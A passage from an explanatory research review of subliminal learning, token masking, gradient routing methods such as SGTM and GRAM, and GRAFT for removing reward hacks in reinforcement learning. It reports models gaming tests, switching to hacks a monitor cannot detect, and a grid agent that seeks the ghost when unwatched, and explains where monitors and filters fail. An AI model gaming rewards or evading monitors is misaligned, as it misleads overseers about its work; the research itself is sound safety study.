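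The theorem is local, so it doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction over many steps, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. Kitkana and Arora tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and a student with the same initial weights learned to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

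The gradient from copying and the gradient from learning digits were almost at right angles throughout, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the small part of each update that pointed towards learning digits, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but it copied the extra outputs as well as before. This method blocks a direction of the gradient instead of a set of tokens, but computing that direction required labelled digits. To do the same with a language model, a developer would need examples of the hidden trait, which are hard to produce for a trait that nobody suspects.

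### How far the effect extends

Later work has found that transfer can occur even when teacher and student don't share an initialisation, though it is usually slight. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models and counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student. When teacher and student were the same model, Pythia-160M, 97% of students passed this test, and their median rise in probability was 35 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points, although one student gained 61 points.

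Researchers have disputed which training settings the effect depends on, and so whether it matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how many directions the update can take. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% without one, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

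In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute the peak in transfer at middling LoRA ranks to the learning rate. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, the student chose cats 3% of the time with full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA. More unique examples also strengthened transfer, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so LoRA isn't necessary.

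Freezing parameters also withholds gradient, and in these experiments the more restricted updates passed on more of the trait. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce its numbers. They also warn that direct questions can miss most of the transfer. Many students answered "Qwen", their own model's name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite when answering everyday questions.

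Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, which makes it hard to judge how much dangerous behaviour could pass the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the result to a skill. It trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student from the same model on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student's letter counting improved, while a control student stayed at the original score of 26.6%. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own text, but a judge's hidden preference still reached it through the judge's scores. Masking the judge's words would not prevent this, because the student never read them.

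### Finding the tokens to mask

Masking can reduce subliminal learning if the developer knows which tokens to mask. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) compared teacher models with different favourite animals and found that their number sequences were nearly identical except at a few tokens, called divergence tokens. Masking those tokens largely suppressed the transfer of the preference to the student. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly reports that five tokens in each sequence account for about 70% of the difference in likelihood between biased and neutral prompts.

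In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that doesn't require comparison teachers, which are hard to build without knowing the trait. They used gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to a student's preference, then masked tokens or dropped whole examples based on these estimates. In one model with a preference for dogs, training on only the top-ranked 10% of tokens produced the full effect. For elephants, the same method was much worse at separating harmful from harmless tokens. Masking generally located the signal better than dropping whole examples, but no method worked reliably across three models and several animals. The researchers also had to know the trait already, because the estimates required answers that named the animal.

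In some models there may be no small set of tokens to mask, because the overall frequencies of numbers can carry the signal without any individual number looking suspicious. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. Students in the Pythia family still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference, while those in the OLMo family acquired 5% to 36%.

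The same researchers tested a mask that removed possible next tokens from the loss, instead of positions in the text. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's ten most likely next tokens, which sometimes included animal names even when the text mentioned no animals. Removing 43 animal-name tokens sharply reduced the transfer but didn't end it. The remaining tokens may have included words related to the animal, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining signal was unrelated to it.

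### Reward hacking learned from honest answers

Clean data can also pass on unwanted behaviour through text that anyone can read. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with one incorrect test. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the incorrect one, and the researchers counted any such special case as a hack. When a system prompt encouraged the model to hack, it did so 28% of the time.

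The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. They removed by hand two or three hacks that an automated judge had missed, leaving 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the same model on these examples without the encouraging prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When they kept the prompt in the training examples, hacking decreased.

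The filter had judged only the final code, so the honest answers often came with reasoning about the tests. In half of the reasoning, the model mentioned the tests. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that a test was wrong. Sometimes it considered a special case before settling on the correct solution. The training loss included this reasoning, so the model learned to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to.

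Subliminal learning may account for part of the increase, because the student and the teacher were the same model. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. But every model hacked more after this training than after training with the encouraging prompt left in. The visible reasoning probably explains much of this difference, since subliminal transfer between different models is usually weak.

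The experiment used small coding tasks and an artificial mismatch between the generation and training prompts, so it doesn't show that honest examples generally teach hacking. The researchers say this effect is almost certainly not why the leading models of the time hacked their rewards. Readers also disagreed about the mechanism. One pointed out that training on a line of reasoning makes the model write similar reasoning more often, but doesn't necessarily reinforce the computation that produced it. The gradient favours whatever change most easily makes those tokens more likely.

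Masking the reasoning and training only on the final code would help separate these explanations. Several readers proposed this test, and one guessed that most of the extra hacking would disappear. Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable but did not report a result. If the reasoning stayed in the context, the model would learn to write honest code after thinking about a hack, which could make such thoughts less harmful without making them rarer.

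## Gradient routing: confining a capability to removable parameters

A loss mask works only on text that developers have identified, and they usually miss some of the text that teaches an unwanted skill. Gradient routing can still work when some labels are missing. It restricts the updates from labelled examples to parameters that the developers later delete.

Filtering out hazardous text is simpler than gradient routing, but it depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it removes more than 8% of all training data, and the model still learns from the hazardous text that the classifier misses. Cloud and colleagues, who introduced gradient routing in 2024, found signs that parameters trained on labelled examples also absorb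 what the model learns from similar unlabelled ones.

### The routed derivative

If a value v feeds into one or more later values u, backpropagation finds the gradient of the loss L at v by adding up the contributions from all of them:

∂L/∂v = Σ (∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v)

Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight α, which can differ from one training example to the next:

∂L/∂v = Σ α × (∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v)

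If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along a path, an α between 0 and 1 shrinks it, and a negative α reverses its sign. The model's predictions on the example don't change, because the α values apply only in the backward pass.

In code, this takes one line per layer. If a is the layer's output, m is the mask for the current example and sg is the stop-gradient, the program passes on

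m · a + (1 − m) · sg(a)

The two terms always add up to a, so later layers receive the normal value. Only the first term carries a gradient, so the layer receives m times its usual gradient.

The labels determine which parameters each example updates, but they are not part of the loss. Cloud and colleagues consider this a safety advantage. Penalising detected misbehaviour also rewards the model for misbehaving in ways that are harder to detect, while routing the same examples into removable parameters does not.

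The researchers first tried the method on a network that reconstructs handwritten digits after compressing each image into a code of 32 numbers. Such a network normally uses the same features for different digits. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and penalised large code values to encourage specialisation. To check the result, they trained extra decoders that received only half of the code and could not alter it. The decoder given the second half reconstructed 5–9 well but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The main decoder, which received the whole code, reconstructed all ten digits.

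A second demonstration used a language model with 303 million parameters. In such models, every layer reads and adds to a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Wherever the next token was "California", the researchers blocked the gradient to all but one entry of this list in 13 of the model's 20 layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although they had routed only "California". Adding a single number to the entry steered the model towards writing about California.

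### Expand, route, ablate

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new, randomly initialised neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the whole model from scratch on all the data. On selected tokens in the forget data, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

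The researchers sometimes set the lowered learning rate below zero, which makes the original neurons unlearn the token. The method can therefore combine redirection with a penalty.

The researchers tested expand-route-ablate on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When every forget story had a label, filtering produced the model that best resisted relearning. When some labels were missing, expand-route-ablate removed more than filtering did, and the advantage remained after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forget stories. However, expand-route-ablate made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the more text the researchers routed, the worse it got.

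A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Ablation initially raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on virology articles, so it harmed general ability at least as much as virology. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two virology articles. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement barely changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

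### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues redesigned the method to reduce this damage. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and hidden units, which process it. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a few heads and hidden units in every layer as forget parameters. All the others are retain parameters. Training treats three kinds of data differently:

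| Data | When predicting | When updating | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | All parameters active | Gradients for retain parameters set to zero | Forget only |
| Labelled retain data | Forget parameters set to zero | Normal | Retain only |
| Unlabelled data | All parameters active | Normal | Both |

After training, the developers permanently set the forget parameters to zero. The model was already trained to work without them on the labelled retain data, so it needs less repair.

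The other main change is the place where the program blocks the gradient. The original experiments masked the gradients of activations, the values that pass between layers, while SGTM masks the gradients of the parameters themselves. A single hidden unit shows the difference. Suppose its input is 1, its input weight is 2 and its output weight is 3, so the unit's value is 2. If a gradient of 1 arrives at the output, the chain rule gives:

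| Method | Gradient on output weight | Gradient on input weight | Gradient sent to earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Activation gradient masked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Parameter gradients masked | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Masking the activation still lets the output weight learn from the forget example, so some of the knowledge leaks into a parameter that the developers plan to keep. It also blocks a gradient signal that earlier layers need. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by two of gradient routing's inventors, explains that those layers then learn without accounting for how the blocked part of the network will use their output. Masking the parameters instead prevents the leak and preserves the signal to earlier layers. Developers can therefore mask parameters in every layer, whereas the original experiments masked only a few layers and let the rest learn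 from every example.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish, and mixed a varying share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data. Whenever some labels were missing, SGTM removed more Spanish than either filtering or the original form of gradient routing. With 1% missing, it came close to matching a perfect filter. The SGTM model's English was slightly worse, ending at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

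The researchers measured leakage, the share of the unlabelled forget data that in effect reaches the parameters they keep. They estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the ablated model's loss on Spanish, then divided that by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. In one run, the ablated model learned as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. The trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of sizes, all far smaller than current models.

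In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology, the subject the model was meant to forget, made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, while a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Each result is reported as a compute penalty, which is how much less training an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

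| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most knowledge of biology and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the same number of steps on fewer subjects. An experiment with military articles gave similar results. The original form of gradient routing did much worse on Wikipedia. Its final losses were similar to those the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

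### One module for each subject

Some users have good reasons to want dangerous knowledge, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs virology a developer might want to withhold from the public. The developer would have to train two models to serve both groups by filtering data, but could train just one with gradient routing, giving the laboratory the full model and the public a copy with the virology parameters ablated.

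In its standard form, SGTM was poorly suited to giving vetted users access to the capability. Its Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before ablation, so those users would have received a model that was weak in biology. The masks had prevented most of the network from learning the subject. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more units and let biology text update the embeddings and some output weights, the penalty before ablation fell to 30%, and the penalty after ablation was still 88%.

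*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this use, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a module made up of a small group of neurons in every layer. The original network, or core, is always active. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, while the core learns from it only with some probability, which was one half in the main experiment. Raising this probability makes the model better at virology but makes that ability harder to separate from the core. On general text the core learns normally, and training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with one active.

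The researchers measured performance by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model performs as well as one trained on everything. In a test with children's stories on 48 topics, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it kept and 0.77 on topics it removed, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. The score on removed topics is still high because a model can predict most of a story about aliens, for example, from what it learned from other stories.

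In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens in each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They compared five capability profiles, one with no sensitive subject and four with one each. Filtering needed a separate training run for each profile, while GRAM produced all five from a single run with nearly the same results. GRAM's modules also worked together, although training never activated more than one at a time on labelled data, so the same model could serve all 16 combinations of subjects.

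Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They trained a core model without the sensitive subjects, froze it, and trained a removable LoRA adapter for each subject. This matched GRAM with about the same training compute, so the main results don't show that routing during pretraining is necessary. However, combining several adapters lowered performance in every subject, while combining GRAM's modules didn't. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers removed half of the labels, its compute ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

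GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers ran only one model at each of the two largest sizes. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened as models grew, but Roland and colleagues caution that this holds only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack, and absolute ability is what matters to someone trying to misuse a model.

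Anthropic collaborated on the GRAM research, but its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that GRAM has not been used in any of the company's production models and that the company is "not sure it ever will be". Nobody yet knows how to turn a GRAM model into a chat assistant without blurring the separation between its modules, because that requires further training on data that may draw on several subjects at once. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to larger models in later stages of training, at 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The 2024 paper had tried routing in reinforcement learning only in a tiny grid world.

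### Absorption

Absorption is the tendency of the forget parameters, which are assigned to labelled unwanted data, to learn from similar unlabelled data too. Cloud and colleagues proposed that labelled examples build useful features in the forget parameters, and that these features then help to predict unlabelled examples of the same kind. This would reduce the error on those examples, leaving little gradient to build the same features elsewhere.

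A model with two parameters shows why this might work. Let w be a parameter the developer will keep and v one the developer will delete, and let w + v be the strength of the unwanted skill. Both start at 0, and every example of the skill pushes w + v towards 1. Half of the examples have labels and update only v, while the other half update both. With small steps, v grows twice as fast as w, so training ends with v at 2/3 and w at 1/3. Deleting v leaves a third of the skill. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled half and trained w alone, the unlabelled half would have pushed w to 1.

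The protection depends on v being active when the model processes unlabelled examples. If v were switched off for them, the error would remain and w would again rise to 1. DEMix, an older design that gives each type of data its own expert module and uses only one at a time, failed in a similar way. When Cloud and colleagues tested it with incomplete labels, deleting the forget expert improved the model's predictions on forget stories, because the remaining expert had learned more about them from the unlabelled stories.

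Most of the evidence for absorption is indirect. The "California" entry became associated with other states too, and three versions of gradient routing outperformed filtering when labels were missing. Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism more directly by measuring the gradients that new stories produced in a trained SGTM model with all masks off. The gradients from Spanish stories fell mostly on the Spanish parameters. However, this model had trained with perfect labels, so the test shows where gradients go after the parameters have specialised, not how specialisation develops among unlabelled examples. The retain parameters also received gradients of similar size from both languages. The researchers suspect that the gradients' direction also matters, but they did not measure it.

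Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, describe a method that produces a similar separation without masking any gradients to the shared parameters. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article used its own random set of 100 from that pool. Switching off an article's set removed most facts that appeared only in that article, while facts that also appeared elsewhere remained. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article.

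Their explanation is that training on every other article also changes the shared neurons, which disrupts what they learned from this one. The article's own neurons are disturbed less, so they learn its facts first, which removes the error that would have taught those facts to the shared neurons. As expected, giving articles more neurons in common slightly increased leakage. Absorption also removes this error, but here the removable neurons learn first because fewer other examples disturb them. Gradient routing may also benefit from reduced interference, since its forget parameters are inactive or frozen for much of the general text. No experiment has separated this effect from absorption.

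Ghosal and colleagues also criticise gradient routing for preventing models from learning jointly from different sources. SGTM's 85% penalty in biology before ablation supports this criticism of strict masking. GRAM avoids much of the problem by letting the core learn from some of the sensitive text, but it therefore relies more on the modules to absorb what is specific to each subject.

Missing labels remain the strongest practical reason to prefer routing to filtering, but most experiments removed labels at random, whereas real classifiers make systematic mistakes. For example, a virology classifier might recognise research papers but miss every laboratory manual, so the module would train only on the papers. Absorption could still help if the two kinds of text used the same features. The Wikipedia test offers some support, because its errors came from a real classifier. Roland and colleagues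 list labels with non-random errors among the main open questions.

### Removing a capability or only access to it

Deleting the forget parameters might destroy the knowledge or only the connections that let the rest of the network use it. If only the connections are gone, a little fine-tuning should restore the skill, as it does after most unlearning methods applied to a finished model. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model in which filtering withstood ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training.

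Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on a mixture that was half biology and counted how many biology tokens each needed to match an unfiltered model. RMU, the standard unlearning method, needed 13 million. The weak filter needed 85 million, and both the strict filter and SGTM needed 92 million. The whole dataset contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the ablated SGTM model needed two-thirds of that amount, which is much closer to relearning the subject than to regaining access to knowledge it still had.

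SGTM started with slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general knowledge, it performed about as well as the weak filter. Its loss on biology fell faster than the weak filter's at first, and then the two curves met. So some of the biology knowledge probably survived in an easily recovered form, though most did not.

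Other experiments gave similar results. On the children's stories, fine-tuning raised GRAM's score on forgotten topics from 0.77 to 0.86 and filtering's from 0.78 to 0.87. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget data, went from 0.84 to 0.98, nearly a full recovery. Ghosal and colleagues used their method to remove the Harry Potter books. Their model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them, and it also resisted prompts optimised to extract the text. An unlearning method applied after training lost its effect within ten steps.

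Ablation therefore comes close to filtering, but filtering is a weaker safeguard than its reputation suggests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a billion-parameter model's training data. After fine-tuning on only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers, the model matched an unfiltered one. This is far less than the 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia test, probably because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages and was unfamiliar with medical papers. Fine-tuning taught the filtered model the style of those papers as well as their content, which made catching up easier.

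Glarou and Jaggi then added a penalty. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the medical documents they had removed. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general performance suffered little. At 113 million parameters, the same approach gave only a threefold improvement. A model that is ignorant of a subject because the gradient was withheld can still learn it, but a penalty during pretraining seems to make that learning harder. A determined attacker could still train on 2 million tokens, which is only a few hundred research papers.

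Quick relearning also doesn't prove that the model had kept the skill, because, as *Selective modularity* points out, even a small amount of fine-tuning might teach a skill the model did not have. Comparing the ablated model with a filtered one is therefore more informative than looking at relearning time alone. If both models learn at the same rate, the ablated one probably contains little that the filtered one lacks.

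All of these tests measure how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues say that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. Two models with similar average loss could still differ greatly in how well they know the few facts that someone planning an attack would need. However, Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM's errors were spread across biology text and not concentrated in a few tokens.

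### Entangled knowledge

Deleting a module removes only what is stored in it. In the two-parameter model, suppose that a harmful skill has strength w + v and a useful skill has half that strength. Training the useful skill to strength ½ with v switched off moves w to 1, which also brings the harmful skill to full strength. Labelled examples of the harmful skill then produce no error, so v stays at 0 and deleting it has no effect.

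Researchers call such skills entangled. Designing a biological weapon requires much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology, and a model that learns enough ordinary biology may be able to work out the rest. Filtering has the same problem, since a model can learn the harmful skill from the useful data alone. The Wikipedia articles are a harmless example. A model retrained without a given article could still predict some facts that appeared only in that article, and so could the model of Ghosal and colleagues after they had switched the article off.

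Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing may improve the trade-off between removing a dangerous skill and keeping related ones. SGTM's results support this, since it removed more biology than either of the two filters while its results on medicine and chemistry fell between theirs. *Selective modularity* is more hopeful, noting that human expertise can be surprisingly narrow, as with a pure mathematician who struggles to learn programming. Developers might also be able to disable a broad skill by removing a few concepts on which it depends. No experiment has shown this for a dangerous capability, and Anthropic describes entanglement as a deeper open problem because some knowledge may be impossible to separate by any method.

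### Knowledge rederived in context

A capable model might recover missing knowledge without any change to its parameters. An attacker could paste virology papers into the prompt, or the model could infer the missing facts from general biology. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to supplied documents as filtering is, and they recommend it as one of several layers of defence.

A reader of the announcement by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could learn continually and work out whatever they lacked. The reply was that it would, because a model that has to read millions of tokens of virology before it can help needs more computing power than one that already knows the subject. A developer who hosts the model can also watch for such prompts and intervene. *Selective modularity* argues similarly that a model that must derive harmful information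 by reasoning in its context is less effective and easier to monitor.

This reply is reasonable for models that developers run on their own computers. It is much weaker for models with published weights, because nobody can monitor what users paste into them or how they fine-tune them. The advantage also shrinks as models get better at reasoning, because they need fewer supplied documents and fewer visible steps to reach the same conclusion.

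## Routing reward hacking into parameters that are then removed

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data, so developers can't label the data in advance. To keep reward hacks out of training, they depend on a monitor that checks each trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task. Monitors recognise only some kinds of hack. If developers penalise or discard only the flagged trajectories, training still rewards the other kinds.

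In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a simple question-answering task. The model receives a reward of 1 for correctly answering a question such as what colour a banana is. A deliberate flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", and the monitor flags all of them except "indeed".

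Suppose the model gives three answers to the same question. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. (It also rescales the weights, which doesn't change their signs.)

| Answer | Reward | Flagged? | Weight with no intervention | Weight with a penalty of 1 | Weight with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 1.0 | No | −0.07 | +0.27 | −0.05 |
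| "actually yellow" | 1.1 | Yes | +0.03 | −0.63 | None |
| "indeed yellow" | 1.1 | No | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.05 |

The penalty discourages "actually", but it still reinforces "indeed" more than the plain answer, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that order. Filtering takes "actually" out of the comparison and leaves "indeed" as the best answer. When Ward and colleagues trained a small model with the penalty, it learned to say "indeed" consistently.

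### An agent that knew when it was watched

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues tried routing on an early version of this problem. Their agent, a network with 273,000 parameters, moved around a grid of 25 squares. The episode ended when it reached either of two squares, a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted the agent to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost, but they could tell which one it had reached only if they were watching that square. The agent could see which squares they were watching.

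Ordinary training gave a reward of −1 for reaching a watched ghost and +1 for reaching either square in any other case. The agent learned to avoid the ghost when the researchers were watching it and to head for a nearby ghost when they weren't. An agent trained only on episodes with a visible ending never learned the task. Another agent trained on equally few episodes eventually succeeded when the researchers could see every ending and sampled from all the episodes, so scarce data doesn't explain the failure.

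For gradient routing, the researchers gave the agent two modules. Episodes that ended at a watched diamond updated only the diamond module, and episodes that ended at a watched ghost updated only the ghost module. All other episodes updated the whole network. After training, they ran the agent on the diamond module alone. With 5% of squares watched, it did about as well as the other methods with 30%. The method depends on the remaining module behaving sensibly by itself, and Cloud and colleagues warned that this would not hold in general.

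### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to language models and called the result Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT).

1. The developers freeze a pretrained model and add two adapters of equal size, each a small group of new neurons in every layer. One is the retain adapter and the other is the forget adapter.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters active. The environment scores each trajectory as usual, and the monitor flags the hacks it recognises.
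3. Unflagged trajectories update both adapters. Flagged trajectories update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The model also practises with only the retain adapter active, usually in a separate "anchor" environment that doesn't allow hacks. This trains the model in the form that users will get.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

The flag determines which parameters learn from a trajectory but doesn't change the reward. "Actually" and "indeed" both earn 1.1, so the model gains nothing by switching from one to the other. If flagged trajectories were instead penalized by 1, the same switch would raise the reward by 1.

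GRAFT is designed to keep the flag from accidentally becoming a penalty. Blocking the retain adapter's update roughly halves the push towards a flagged hack, and the doubling in step 3 corrects for this. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would in effect be part of the reward. The Adam optimizer could undo this correction because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so GRAFT calculates that size from the gradients as they would be without routing.

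GRAFT also leaves flagged trajectories out of the group average used as the baseline. They tend to have high rewards, so including them would give the unflagged ones negative weights overall. In the banana example, leaving them out gives the plain answer a weight of −0.05 and "indeed" a weight of +0.05.

Those are the same weights as under filtering, so at the start of training the retain adapter gets the same push towards "indeed" as a filtered model would. If GRAFT ends up with fewer undetected hacks, it must be because of what the forget adapter does later in training.

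### Results in three settings

The main reinforcement-learning experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a number game. The model had to combine a few given integers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned one file with its solution and another with the test that checked it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by deleting the rule about using each number once, or by changing the numbers to make the problem easier. The monitor detected only the first of these.

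After a short warm-up that made exploration more consistent, the model hacked 4.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning with no intervention taught it to replace the test in most trajectories. A penalty on flagged trajectories stopped this completely, but the model learned to delete the rule instead, in about 26% of trajectories. The size of the penalty made little difference. Since the monitor couldn't detect the second hack, a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. When Ward and colleagues chose among the baseline models using only the measures such a developer would have, they picked a penalised model that hacked 28% of the time.

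With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of trajectories while both adapters were active. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacks of every kind to 1.6%. On a version of the game that made cheating impossible, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model. (An appendix gives a larger gain, from 60.2% to 79.2%.) Updating both adapters on every trajectory and then deleting one produced a model that solved about as many problems but hacked 22% of the time, so the routing caused most of the reduction in hacking.

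The forget adapter had learned something broader than one specific hack. On programming problems presented in a similar format, the model with both adapters often wrote the visible test's expected answers directly into its code, a hack it could not have practised in the number game. It hacked 39.6% of these problems, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. But in four of five formats that differed more from the training format, the adapter had almost no effect on hacking.

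In the second experiment, the researchers trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments, including the one with the banana question. Hacking was impossible on half of the prompts in each environment. Penalties and filtering left high rates of hacking, almost all of it in forms that the monitor couldn't detect. GRAFT left the least hacking of any method, and its final model did better than the starting model at the intended tasks. However, the anchor training in these environments did penalise flagged trajectories, so the monitor affected the reward in a fifth of the samples. When the researchers used the unhackable prompts as the anchor instead, the final model still didn't hack, but they couldn't rule out that the anchor training had caused the improvement on the tasks.

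In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of stronger models doing programming tasks as agents. Half of the transcripts contained reward hacks, but only a fifth of those had labels. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that asked it to cheat.

| Training | Hacking when the prompt asked for it |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| All hacks filtered out with perfect labels | About 30% |
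| GRAFT without routing | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also produced as many correct solutions as perfect filtering did. Ward and colleagues note that developers may not want a model that ignores such a request, and they present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can suppress a tendency. Without the prompt, most methods had hacking rates below about 5%, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues trained only one model with each method, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

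### Why hacks that the monitor missed also disappeared

Undetected hacks still update the retain adapter, so something must make them rarer or weaken their effect. Ward and colleagues offer three explanations.

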